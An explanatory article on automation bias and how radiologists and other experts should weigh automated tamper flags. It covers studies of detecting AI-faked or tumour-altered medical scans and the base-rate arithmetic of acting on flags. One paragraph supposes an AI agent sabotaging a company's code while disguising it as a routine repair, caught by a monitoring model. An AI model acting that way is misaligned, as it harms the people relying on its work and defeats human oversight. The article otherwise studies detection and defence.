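# Expert deference to automated tamper flags and the oversight failures that follow

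## What a tamper flag is and what the expert is asked to do with it

A tamper flag is an automated verdict that somebody has manipulated an item, or that the item is not what it appears to be. The item might be a medical scan, a figure in a research paper, a news video, a computer program or the output of an AI system. An expert then decides what to do about the flag. This works well when the expert can see the manipulation, but often they can't. Radiologists, for example, miss many AI-made fakes even when they know fakes are present.

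Suppose a radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's chest, a stack of X-ray cross-sections that show the lungs in three dimensions. The lungs look healthy, but software running beside the image viewer has flagged the scan as tampered with and coloured a small region of the right lung. The radiologist enlarges the region, and it looks like normal lung.

Detectors of roughly this kind exist in research. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained one that labels a whole chest scan as pristine or tampered and provides a coloured map of the areas that most influenced the result. It cuts each cross-section into small overlapping squares, learns which squares matter, combines the cross-sections in blocks of 32 and gives each block a probability of tampering. The highest block probability becomes the scan's score, so one suspicious block is enough to flag the whole scan.

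The hard test for such software is a fake from an image generator it wasn't trained on. On that test the detector reached an average AUC of 92.0. AUC is the chance, here in per cent, that a detector scores a randomly chosen tampered scan above a randomly chosen genuine one; guessing gives 50. Results ranged from 84.2 to 99.3, depending on which generators made the training and test fakes. The map's hottest point fell inside the altered region about 71% of the time, so in roughly three tampered scans out of ten it would direct the radiologist to the wrong spot. A variant of the detector did slightly better on the verdict, with an AUC of 93.5, but its map found the altered region only 6% of the time, so a detector can give good verdicts even when its map is useless. All the scans came from one public collection of chest CTs, and Pontorno and colleagues leave open how the detector would do on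 other organs or with other hospitals' scanner settings.

### Four things the radiologist can do

The radiologist can ignore the flag, discard the scan, repeat it or investigate. Ignoring the flag does no harm if the scan is genuine, but can lead to a patient's death if it is fake. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, gave radiologists scans with fake or erased lung cancers. The radiologists judged that a third of the fake cancers called for immediate surgery or biopsy, and they passed nearly all the patients with erased cancers as healthy. Since the lungs in this case look normal, the fear is that a tumour has been erased and the patient will go home untreated.

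Discarding the scan protects the patient from a diagnosis based on a falsified image, but it leaves the clinic without a scan. If the flag was wrong, the radiologist has thrown away good evidence.

A repeat scan is an imperfect compromise. It exposes the patient to another dose of X-rays, takes up a slot on the scanner and adds days of worry, all for no benefit if the flag was wrong. It is also a weaker check than it seems. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans inside a working hospital network with a hidden device attached to the scanner, and they point out that malware could also be placed in the program that displays the images. A second scan that travels the same route may arrive with the same tumour missing.

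Investigating means asking who handled the file and when. If the flag is right, the answer may matter well beyond one patient. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, imagine an extortionist who alters a few scans and then charges the hospital to learn which ones. If the flag is wrong, technicians lose hours and a colleague may be wrongly suspected. Which of the four responses is best depends on how likely the flag is to be true, and the radiologist can't tell that from the image.

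### Flag against truth

The radiologist's situation depends on whether the software flagged the scan and whether the scan is fake.

| | The scan is a fake | The scan is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Software flags it** | True flag. Acting on it is correct. | False alarm. Acting on it is a commission error. |
| **Software does not flag it** | Miss. Passing the scan because no flag appeared is an omission error. | Correct clearance. Carrying on is correct. |

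The usual measures of a detector come from this table. Sensitivity is the share of manipulated items that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. A developer can measure both in a laboratory, using items already known to be manipulated or genuine. The radiologist instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged item has been manipulated. This also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are manipulated. Where manipulation is rare, most flags can be false even when the detector is good. A laboratory can set the base rate in its own tests, but a hospital would have to estimate its base rate from manipulations that its staff mostly cannot see.

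A person who receives many false or unimportant flags may also start to answer them more slowly, or stop answering. This is called alert fatigue, and it works in the opposite direction from the errors of excessive trust that psychologists studied first.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

That study began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether cockpit automation that removes some human errors might introduce others. They called the problem automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two forms of it. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make commission errors when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information,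 or despite information that contradicts it.

One of the experiments in that report gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight task. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

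People using the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They also followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of the six cases where its instruction was wrong, and 23% followed it in all six. The participants guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors.

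Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. By a rough calculation from Skitka's averages, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If people had kept relying on it to the same degree, it would have stopped being a net help once it failed on about one event in five. The exact threshold means little because these were students at a simulator, but the result shows that an aid can be worth having even if it causes errors that people would not otherwise make.

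Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies up to that point and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They use the term to mean paying less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it. Simple practice did not eliminate it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps close to the original idea, defining automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis, though the bias's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. In one experiment it cites, with 2,784 people labelling data, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting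 it took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. If the effect of effort carries over to tamper flags, it would be a problem, since telephoning a scanner technician takes much more effort than fixing a label.

### Deference is not always a mistake

In Skitka's experiment, anyone who followed a wrong instruction clearly made a mistake, because the correct answer was on the screen. The radiologist with the flagged scan has no such answer to check the flag against, so we need to separate two ideas that people treat as one in everyday talk about trusting the machine.

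Deference means acting on the detector's verdict instead of one's own judgement, and the term does not imply blame. If nine in ten of a detector's flags are true and the radiologist can see nothing either way, it is sensible to treat a flagged scan as suspect. One time in ten this will be wrong, and the outcome will count as a commission error even though the radiologist reasoned well.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or over one's own correct judgement. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, emphasises the second case, in which people defer even though thinking for themselves would have led them to a different and correct conclusion. A radiologist who cannot see the manipulation has no correct judgement of their own to abandon, so bias here probably means treating the flag as more certain than the detector's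 record warrants, or skipping an available check, such as the phone call.

The same difficulty affects appropriate reliance, the standard researchers usually set for people who work with automation. It means following the automation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Someone who can't tell which is the case can't aim for that flag by flag. They have to settle for a sensible policy towards flags in general, and will get some cases wrong however careful they are.

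### Who can check, and how

Some experts can check a flag by looking at the flagged material themselves. A crude forgery, such as a tumour pasted by software from one patient's scan into another's, leaves severed airways and mismatched grain at its edges, which a radiologist can spot. The radiologist can use the flag to decide what to examine, then judge from the scan whether it was altered.

Other recipients can see no sign of tampering in the item but can check it by other means. A hospital, for example, can check the file's history. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, an overview of security for the archives in which hospitals store scans, describes audit logs that keep a permanent record of who created, changed, used or sent patient data, and warns that the log server is an attractive target for attackers. A digital signature is a stronger check. It is a code computed from the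 file when the scanner creates it, and it no longer matches if anybody changes the file afterwards. Mirsky recommends such signatures, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Radiological Society of North America (2026), in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, likewise lists signatures tied to the technologist who took the image, along with invisible watermarks.

These checks help only if somebody switched them on before the scan, and hospitals have been slow to adopt even simpler protections. When Mirsky and colleagues asked a supplier with more than 2,000 installations why its customers did not encrypt traffic on their imaging networks, the supplier answered that "it is not common practice". An intact signature is good evidence that nobody altered the scan after the scanner signed it. A broken signature or an unexpected log entry proves only that something changed. It does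 not establish tampering, because hospitals also change image files for legitimate reasons, such as removing a patient's name before sharing a scan for research.

Some recipients cannot check a flag at all. A radiologist who reads scans overnight for a clinic in another city may have only the images. The patient has gone home, somebody else controls the logs, and nobody answers the phone. The radiologist can then rely only on what they know about the detector's track record. Their inability to check depends on the situation as much as on the person, and it may end when the clinic opens in the morning.

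A flag is uncheckable if the recipient cannot tell whether it is true by using their own skill to examine the item. For example, a flag on a scan is uncheckable if examining the scan more closely doesn't help the radiologist judge it, whether or not they also have a log to consult.

### Where such flags turn up

Experts outside medicine also receive tamper flags. Journals run software over the figures in submitted papers to find duplicated or spliced images. An editor can often see a duplicated panel once the software has circled it, and can otherwise ask the researchers for their raw data. A newsroom with a flagged video can call whoever filmed it or look for other footage of the same event, if the deadline allows.

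Publishers sign their software so that users can confirm where it came from. A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering, because attackers may have altered the program before the publisher signed it. A security tool may therefore be right to flag a correctly signed program.

A flag on a student essay marks the text as machine-written. The lecturer has no untouched original to compare the essay with. Earlier drafts or a conversation with the student can help, but a student may explain an essay well without having written it, or be too nervous to explain their own work.

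The newest setting is a pipeline in which one AI reviews another's outputs or actions and may pass cases to a person. A monitoring model might flag a change to a company's code as sabotage disguised as a routine repair. The person who receives that flag can, in principle, read the code and the record of what the AI agent did. In practice, their ability to check the flag depends on how many such changes arrive in a day and whether they understand the code well enough to recognise sabotage.

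## Tests of whether experts can see the manipulation

Researchers have tested whether experts can see a forgery by mixing fake medical images with genuine ones and asking specialists to tell them apart. The specialists usually do better than chance but still miss many of the fakes. They seem to do worst on genuine scans that have been partly altered, although the studies of these are small.

### Wholly synthetic X-rays

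*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026), published in *Radiology* in March 2026, reports a test of 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, with between 0 and 40 years of experience. The test used 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Of these, 154 showed various parts of the body, including 77 fakes made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other 110 were chest X-rays, including 55 fakes from RoentGen, a generator that Stanford researchers built for chest images.

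The 17 radiologists first rated the quality of the 154 images and gave diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers then asked if they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of them (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated, but this figure doesn't show how many of the fakes they caught.

After the researchers told them about the fakes, the radiologists sorted the first set with an average accuracy of 75% and the chest set with 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the first set ran from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but musculoskeletal radiologists did better than the rest. That may be because the fakes had flaws in the bones. RSNA lists overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and suspiciously clean fractures among the signs of a fake.

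Tordjman and colleagues also tested four AI models on the images. On the first set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the chest set, their scores ranged from 52% to 89%. The two best models on the first set were both from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o had made the fakes, but even GPT-4o missed some of them. All four models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

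Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. Four radiologists judged 1,600 chest X-rays one at a time and caught only 45% of the fakes. They caught 56% of the half that the generators made from a written description alone, and 34% of the half made by adding disease to a healthy person's real X-ray.

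An earlier study, *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), was much more optimistic. Its radiologists recognised 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of genuine ones, and reached 96.7% accuracy when they voted together. The paper concludes that generators cannot yet make highly realistic radiological images, but Wang's results suggest that this conclusion is out of date. Voting probably wouldn't have helped Wang's readers, because it only helps if each voter is right more often than wrong. If three readers each catch 34% of fakes and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will catch only about 27%.

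### Genuine scans altered in one place

A generator that makes a whole image has to invent all of the anatomy, and any part may look wrong, but when an attacker changes one place in a genuine scan, nearly everything the radiologist sees is real. The patient's history is also less likely to expose a local change, because the rest of the anatomy still matches the patient's old scans. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that a radiologist with access to earlier images and clinical notes could spot a wholly different image.

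In the first well-known test, in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 CT scans and did not tell them about any tampering. Software had added cancers to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of the scans with added cancers. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancers removed (90%, though the paper's summary gives 94%). They made only one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans, so they were clearly competent at diagnosis. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where a cancer had been.

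Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the fakes among 20 new scans. The warning helped with added cancers, though these still fooled the radiologists 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. It barely helped with removals, which fooled them 87% or 90% of the time, respectively. In 30 judgements of places where the software had erased a cancer, the radiologists recognised two erasures. They also reported five erasures in 23 judgements of places that nobody had touched, so their reports of erasures were wrong more often than right. With three readers and 20 scans, the exact rates mean little, but the results give no sign that a warned radiologist can tell when a tumour has been erased.

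Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test with mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. They trained a generator to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from others. Five breast radiologists then judged 436 images, half of them fake. They caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes, 46% on average.

The same radiologists next studied 100 pairs of genuine and altered mammograms, each with a picture of the difference, and then judged 440 new images. On average they now caught 49% of the fakes, but the share of genuine images they accepted fell from 83% to 78%. This kind of training seems to help some readers and confuse others. Two readers improved by 14 and 16 percentage points, while the least experienced, who had been in breast imaging for less than a year, went from catching 44% of fakes to 27%.

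Later work on local alteration mostly comes from researchers who want realistic images for training diagnostic software. In *Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis* (2024), two radiologists judged CT scans with real or synthetic tumours in the liver, pancreas or kidneys, and one of them mistook most of the synthetic tumours for real ones. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists assessed 100 mammograms from which a generator had removed the lesions. Some of these images got top marks for realism from everyone who reviewed them. None of the 100 images was genuine, however, so the ratings can't show whether the radiologists could tell altered images from genuine ones.

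The closest to a proper test of current generators is Wang's, which produced the 34% figure for fakes built on a real X-ray. Even in that test, the generator redrew the whole image, which gave it more chances to make a visible mistake than an attacker who alters one spot would have.

### Tissue slides

The evidence on pathologists, who diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, is patchier. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed 816 people 16 images of mouse kidney tissue, half of them fake. The 526 participants with experience of tissue images classified 69.3% correctly, against 54.5% for the 290 without it. However, the "experts" of the title were mainly undergraduates, and Hartung and colleagues accept that an experienced pathologist might do better. They also found that a forger needs very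 few genuine images. They trained the generator on either three or 15, and the fakes based on 15 were harder to spot.

Two later studies tested practising specialists. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), Li, Xing and colleagues gave one pathologist 50 real and 50 synthetic tissue images, and the pathologist scored 74.1%. In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals* (2025), four pathologists who knew kidney cancer well judged 80 small image patches, half of them synthetic, and did no better than chance. Five pathologists are too few to settle whether professionals do much better than Hartung's students, but these results give no reason to think they do.

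### What a warning does

A warning can help experts by getting them to look for signs of forgery they would otherwise ignore. It can also just make them more willing to call an image fake. They will then catch more fakes without getting better at telling them from genuine images, and they will doubt more genuine images too. To tell which has happened, we need to know how many genuine images they doubted as well as how many fakes they caught. We also can't read Tordjman's results as a rise from 41% to 75%, because 41% is a share of radiologists and 75% is a share of answers that were correct.

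The studies vary widely in how often readers doubted genuine material.

| Study | Share of fakes in the set | Genuine items doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chest X-rays | 80% | 7.6% |
| Hartung and colleagues, experienced students | 50% | 31% |
| Mirsky and colleagues, search for removed cancers | 50% | 22% |
| Zhou and colleagues, mixed mammograms | 50% | 0% to 39%, depending on the reader |
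| Zhou and colleagues, all-genuine mammograms | 0% | 8% to 47%, depending on the reader |

The last row is the most worrying for a hospital. Zhou and colleagues gave their radiologists 100 genuine mammograms before the mixed test, without saying whether any were fake. One radiologist accepted only 60% of them as real, but accepted 94% of the genuine images in the later set, where half were fakes. Zhou and colleagues think that seeing fakes helped the readers recognise real images. Practice may also have helped, as the mixed set came second. Either way, the images in a clinic are far more like the all-genuine set, and a radiologist there may never see a confirmed fake to compare them with.

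Genuine images can look odd for ordinary reasons. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), two less experienced radiologists called real X-rays synthetic because they didn't recognise devices such as pacemakers, catheters and surgical clips. In *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), a study of dental X-rays, readers classed 38.9% of the genuine images as synthetic when their answers were weighted by certainty. The researchers had deliberately kept images with metal objects and positioning errors because dentists see these often.

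A half-fake test differs from a clinic in other ways too. The readers in these tests only had to decide whether each image was real, whereas a working radiologist is looking for disease and has no particular reason to suspect the file. The radiologist may, however, have an earlier scan for comparison, which could help quite a lot. When Wang and colleagues showed each edited X-ray that a reader had missed beside a genuine one, the readers picked out the fake about 80% of the time. But they knew that exactly one of the two was fake, which a radiologist in a clinic would not know, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

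An expert's suspicion, like an automated flag, is more likely to be right when more of the images are fake. In Wang's study, 96% of the images that readers called fake were fake, but so were four out of five images in the whole set.

### Why diagnostic skill is not enough

An expert can find a small tumour in a CT scan and still be unable to tell that software put it there, probably because the fake contains what the expert has learned to look for. According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, the radiologists in Tordjman's study diagnosed the fake and genuine X-rays equally well, with about 92% accuracy. The four pathologists in *Delta Marches* also averaged 92% when grading tumours on both real and synthetic patches, although they couldn't tell the two apart.

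The traces that reveal a fake are often in fine texture and noise, which have little to do with the diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that their radiologists may have missed such traces through inattentional blindness, in which people overlook something obvious while searching for something else. Lack of feedback probably also matters, because a radiologist can learn from a biopsy that a diagnosis was wrong but rarely has a way to find out that an image was fake.

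Hartung's comparison of students shows that some familiarity with the material helps, but the benefit of extra years of practice is much less clear. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists were 61.2% accurate, with no significant difference between levels of training. *When expertise fails* (2026) found that trainee dermatologists spotted a fake picture of vitiligo, a skin condition, more often than senior ones did, but that study used a single fake image. In Wang's study, however, the reader with four years of experience caught only about 12% of the fakes built on real X-rays, while the three with 13 to 20 years caught between 30% and 51%. These studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't count on its most senior radiologist to settle whether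 a flag is correct.

### How detectors do on unfamiliar generators

Software can measure the fine traces that experts overlook. Li and colleagues tested their detector against three specialists. It scored 95.8% on tissue images, against 74.1% for the pathologist, and 89.8% on ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images, against 72.3% for a radiologist. But the detector had trained on fakes from the same generators, and a real attacker may use a different one. On fake retina photographs from a generator that was not used in its training, its accuracy was 86.6%. Adding a few examples from the new generator raised this by about two percentage points.

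Other detectors' performance drops much more. Pontorno and colleagues ran 14 rival detectors through the same test as their own. Theirs averaged an AUC of 92.0, the best rival averaged 82.9, and 11 of the 14 scored between 62 and 74. A high AUC doesn't guarantee useful flags, because someone also has to choose the score at which a flag appears, and a cut-off that works for familiar fakes may not work for new ones. The best rival, for example, ranked scans fairly well but did much worse when it had to give a yes or no answer.

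Removed tumours may be hard to detect for software as well as for people. Pontorno and colleagues note that one earlier detector, trained without labelled fakes, works well on added tumours but poorly on removed ones, because the filled-in region closely resembles healthy tissue.

Newer detectors have better reported results. *MedForge* (2026) describes one that was more than 89% accurate on each of four collections of fakes from unfamiliar generators. These results may be somewhat inflated, because two of the collections contained only fakes and the researchers added genuine X-rays from another source. A detector could score well on such a mixture partly by telling the sources apart. *CTForensics* (2026) offers a broader test, with 75,990 images and ten generators. Its detector also performed well, but it assesses single cross-sections, not the whole scans that radiologists read.

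Detectors not built for medical or scientific images can be close to useless on them. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (2025) tested three commercial products on 48 genuine and 48 fake western blots, pictures of dark bands that biologists use to show which proteins a sample contains. Hive Moderation missed 39 of the fakes. Illuminarty caught 34 but also flagged 28 of the genuine blots, so about 45% of its flags were false even though half of the images were fake. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026) found that neither trained researchers nor the commercial detectors it tested could reliably identify altered blots and tumour photographs.

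## What a flag is worth to someone who cannot check it

A radiologist who can't judge a flag by looking at the scan can still ask how often such flags are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the answer from the base rate of tampering, the detector's sensitivity and its false alarm rate.

Suppose a hospital runs a detector over 10,000 scans, 10 of which attackers have altered. The detector flags 95% of altered scans and 1% of genuine ones. These figures are made up, and a detector would probably do worse on images from an unfamiliar generator. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 altered scans and 99.9 of the 9,990 genuine ones. The hospital gets about 109 flags, and only 8.7% of them are correct.

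With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false alarm rate, the formula is:

positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here that is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 0.087.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the flag, the odds that a scan is altered are 1 to 999. A flag is 95 times as likely to appear on an altered scan as on a genuine one, a number called its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives odds of 95 to 999, or about 1 to 10.5, which is the same 8.7%. The flag is strong evidence, because it makes tampering about 87 times as probable, but the probability is still low because tampering was so rare to begin with. This problem is common with warnings of rare dangers. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds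 often have low predictive values.

Many experiments use sets in which half the items are fake. If half of the 10,000 scans were altered, the same detector would produce 4,750 true flags and 50 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be true. A participant would be right to trust the flags in that experiment, but would then trust them too much in the clinic. A detector's own score can mislead in the same way. If developers tune the score on a half-fake set, a scan marked "99% likely to be altered" has a 99% chance of being altered in that set, but only about a 9% chance in the hospital.

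### When acting on a flag pays

A flag that is probably false can still be worth acting on if the danger is great enough. Let *M* be the harm from ignoring an altered scan and *A* the harm from acting on a genuine one. If the probability of tampering is *p*, ignoring the flag costs *p* × *M* on average and acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *A*. Acting is better when

*M* / *A* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

At 8.7%, the right-hand side is about 10.5, so acting on the flag is worthwhile only if ignoring it when the scan is altered does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as acting on it when the scan is genuine.

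Whether to act on a flag depends on the action. An erased tumour that goes untreated is plausibly hundreds of times worse than an unnecessary repeat scan, so a repeat easily passes the test. Accusing a technician of tampering probably doesn't, since the accusation would rest on a flag that is wrong about 91% of the time. The formula also assumes that acting prevents the harm. If malware on the network would erase the tumour from every second repeat scan too, the repeat prevents only half the harm, and the required ratio roughly doubles to 21.

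The hospital's bigger problem is that it doesn't know the base rate, which strongly affects both the predictive value and the required ratio.

| Altered scans per 10,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are true | Acting pays if *M* / *A* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 10 | 109 | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 194 | 49% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 99% | 0.01 |

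The hospital can't detect a small number of altered scans by counting flags. With no altered scans, it would expect 100 flags, give or take about 10 by chance, so it couldn't tell a month with 109 flags from an ordinary one. It could easily detect a hundred altered scans, provided it knew its false alarm rate.

### Review without new information

A hospital with 109 flags will probably ask someone to review them. Suppose the radiologist who does this can't tell true flags from false ones, but feels that they can't all be right and dismisses half of them, in effect at random. About 55 flags remain, of which 4.75 are true on average. The predictive value is still 8.7%, and the hospital has halved both its false alarms and its true detections, the same result it could have had by switching the detector off every other day.

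If the reviewer dismisses the same share of true flags as of false ones, *s* and *f* shrink by the same factor, which cancels out of the formula. The policy's average loss changes linearly with the share dismissed, so it is lowest at one extreme. The reviewer should dismiss none of the flags if they are worth acting on and all of them if they aren't. The main exception is a hospital that lacks the resources to investigate every flag, which may have no better option than investigating a random sample.

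A reviewer who dismisses more flags on busy afternoons will get the same result as one who tosses a coin. So will a reviewer who dismisses a flag because the region looks healthy, if erased tumours leave regions that look just as healthy.

A reviewer with a little skill does better, though perhaps by less than one would hope. In Wang's study of chest X-rays, readers caught 34% of the fakes built on a real image and doubted 7.6% of the genuine images. Suppose our radiologist does equally well on the flagged scans and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. Keeping only the flags on scans that also look suspicious would leave about 11 flags, of which 30% would be true, but it would discard two thirds of the true detections. A flagged scan that looked fine to this radiologist would still have a 6.4% chance of being altered, not much below the 8.7% before anyone looked. So even a reviewer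 who can sometimes spot a fake has poor grounds for dismissing a flag because the scan looks normal.

### Evidence that changes the odds

Further evidence helps only if it turns up at different rates in altered and genuine scans, so that its likelihood ratio differs from one. File history can meet this condition. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the log shows an unexplained change for 80% of altered scans and 4% of genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and finding such a change on a flagged scan raises the probability of tampering from 8.7% to about 66%. A clean log lowers it to about 2%. An attacker who can edit the log would move both results back towards 8.7%.

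A repeat scan can be more decisive if it reaches the radiologist by a route the attacker doesn't control. If a tumour appears on the second scan 90% of the time when somebody erased it from the first, and 1% of the time otherwise, seeing it there raises the probability of erasure to about 90%. If the attacker does control the route, the radiologist may learn nothing from a second scan that matches the first.

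The hospital could also buy another detector. If the new one has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the old one's, the two likelihood ratios multiply. The odds after two flags are 95 × 95 to 999, a probability of about 90%. Independence means that among genuine scans, a false alarm from one detector doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and that the same holds for misses among altered scans. If the two detectors make identical errors, the second flags every scan the first does, so the probability stays at 8.7%. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) makes the same point about a person and a machine, which are redundant if their information is perfectly correlated.

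Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between, and even a modest overlap in their errors does a lot of damage.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that a scan with both flags is altered |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 90% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 8.7% |

Two detectors trained on the same public collection of scans could easily share one in ten of their false alarms, for example because the collection includes few scans with pacemakers. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier how often the two products wrongly flag the same genuine scans, since their separate accuracy figures don't show this.

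Checks take time and money, and sometimes require an extra dose of X-rays. A conclusive check is worth doing if that burden is smaller than the harm the hospital would expect from its best policy without checking. That expected harm is the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *A*. If a missed erasure is 100 times as bad as a needless repeat scan, the best policy without checking is to repeat every flagged scan, which results in an average of about 0.91 needless repeat scans per flag. A telephone call that settled the question would almost certainly be less of a burden.

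### How people respond to alarms

All this describes what a well-informed person should do. Psychologists who study alarms have found that people follow some of it.

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies how people use automation, distinguishes compliance from reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. A radiologist who orders a repeat for each of the 109 flagged scans is complying, and one who reads the other 9,891 without considering tampering is relying. In the example, reliance is very safe because only about one unflagged scan in 20,000 is altered. In the half-fake set, almost 5% of the unflagged scans would be altered, so the absence of a flag from the same detector deserves much less trust.

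In Meyer's theory, false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance. The distinction grew out of an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people used both valid and invalid warnings poorly. Later experiments have partly supported the theory, though in some, false alarms also made people less willing to rely on silence.

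People usually respond to some alarms and ignore others, although by the arithmetic they should respond to all or none. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true (probability matching), and only about 10% answered all or none.

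Probability matching is a bad policy for flags that nobody can check. A radiologist who used it would act on 8.7% of the 109 flags without knowing which were true, and would catch, on average, fewer than one of the ten altered scans.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarms and looked more closely at individuals. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm marked containers of faulty product. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers but went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. The students had practised with feedback and knew the real figures, but they could not check an alarm.

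When 10% of alarms were true, the students answered about 16% of them by the second half of the session. When 70% or 90% were true, they answered almost all. The averages look like probability matching only because they combine students who behaved differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Students gained as many points for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever fewer than half were true. Manzey and colleagues therefore treat ignoring alarms as rational in this situation, but note that it may not be safe. Missing a tumour could easily be so much worse than answering a false alarm that ignoring alarms would no longer be the best policy.

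The researchers then gave 80 other students a check that took about eight seconds and always showed whether an alarm was true. These students almost never ignored an alarm. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, they checked most of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When nine in ten were true, many students acted without checking, and they were right on only 87%. They seemed to fear a miss more than a false alarm, although the penalty was the same for both. In the conditions with the least reliable alarms, students with the check completed about 61 orders in the competing task, compared with about 75 for students without it. In a third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds and people still used it for most alarms, but in a fourth, extra work did change how they responded.

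This is the most hopeful result for tamper flags, because it suggests that people will tolerate many false alarms if they can check them quickly and reliably. But the students had a perfect check, and the result may not hold when checking is less reliable or means telephoning another hospital and waiting until morning.

### The cost of checking

People seem to show more automation bias when automated advice is harder to check. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. They found the bias even in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. Many researchers had believed it appears only when people juggle several tasks. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing mental load as a remedy. The evidence is rough, since few of the studies tested statistically whether people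 with automation made more automation bias errors than people without it.

The review included only studies in which participants could verify the automation and could do the task by hand, so it provides no direct evidence about flags that nobody can check. Following such a flag needn't be bias if the flag is reliable, so the trend doesn't justify predicting that bias is greatest when no check exists.

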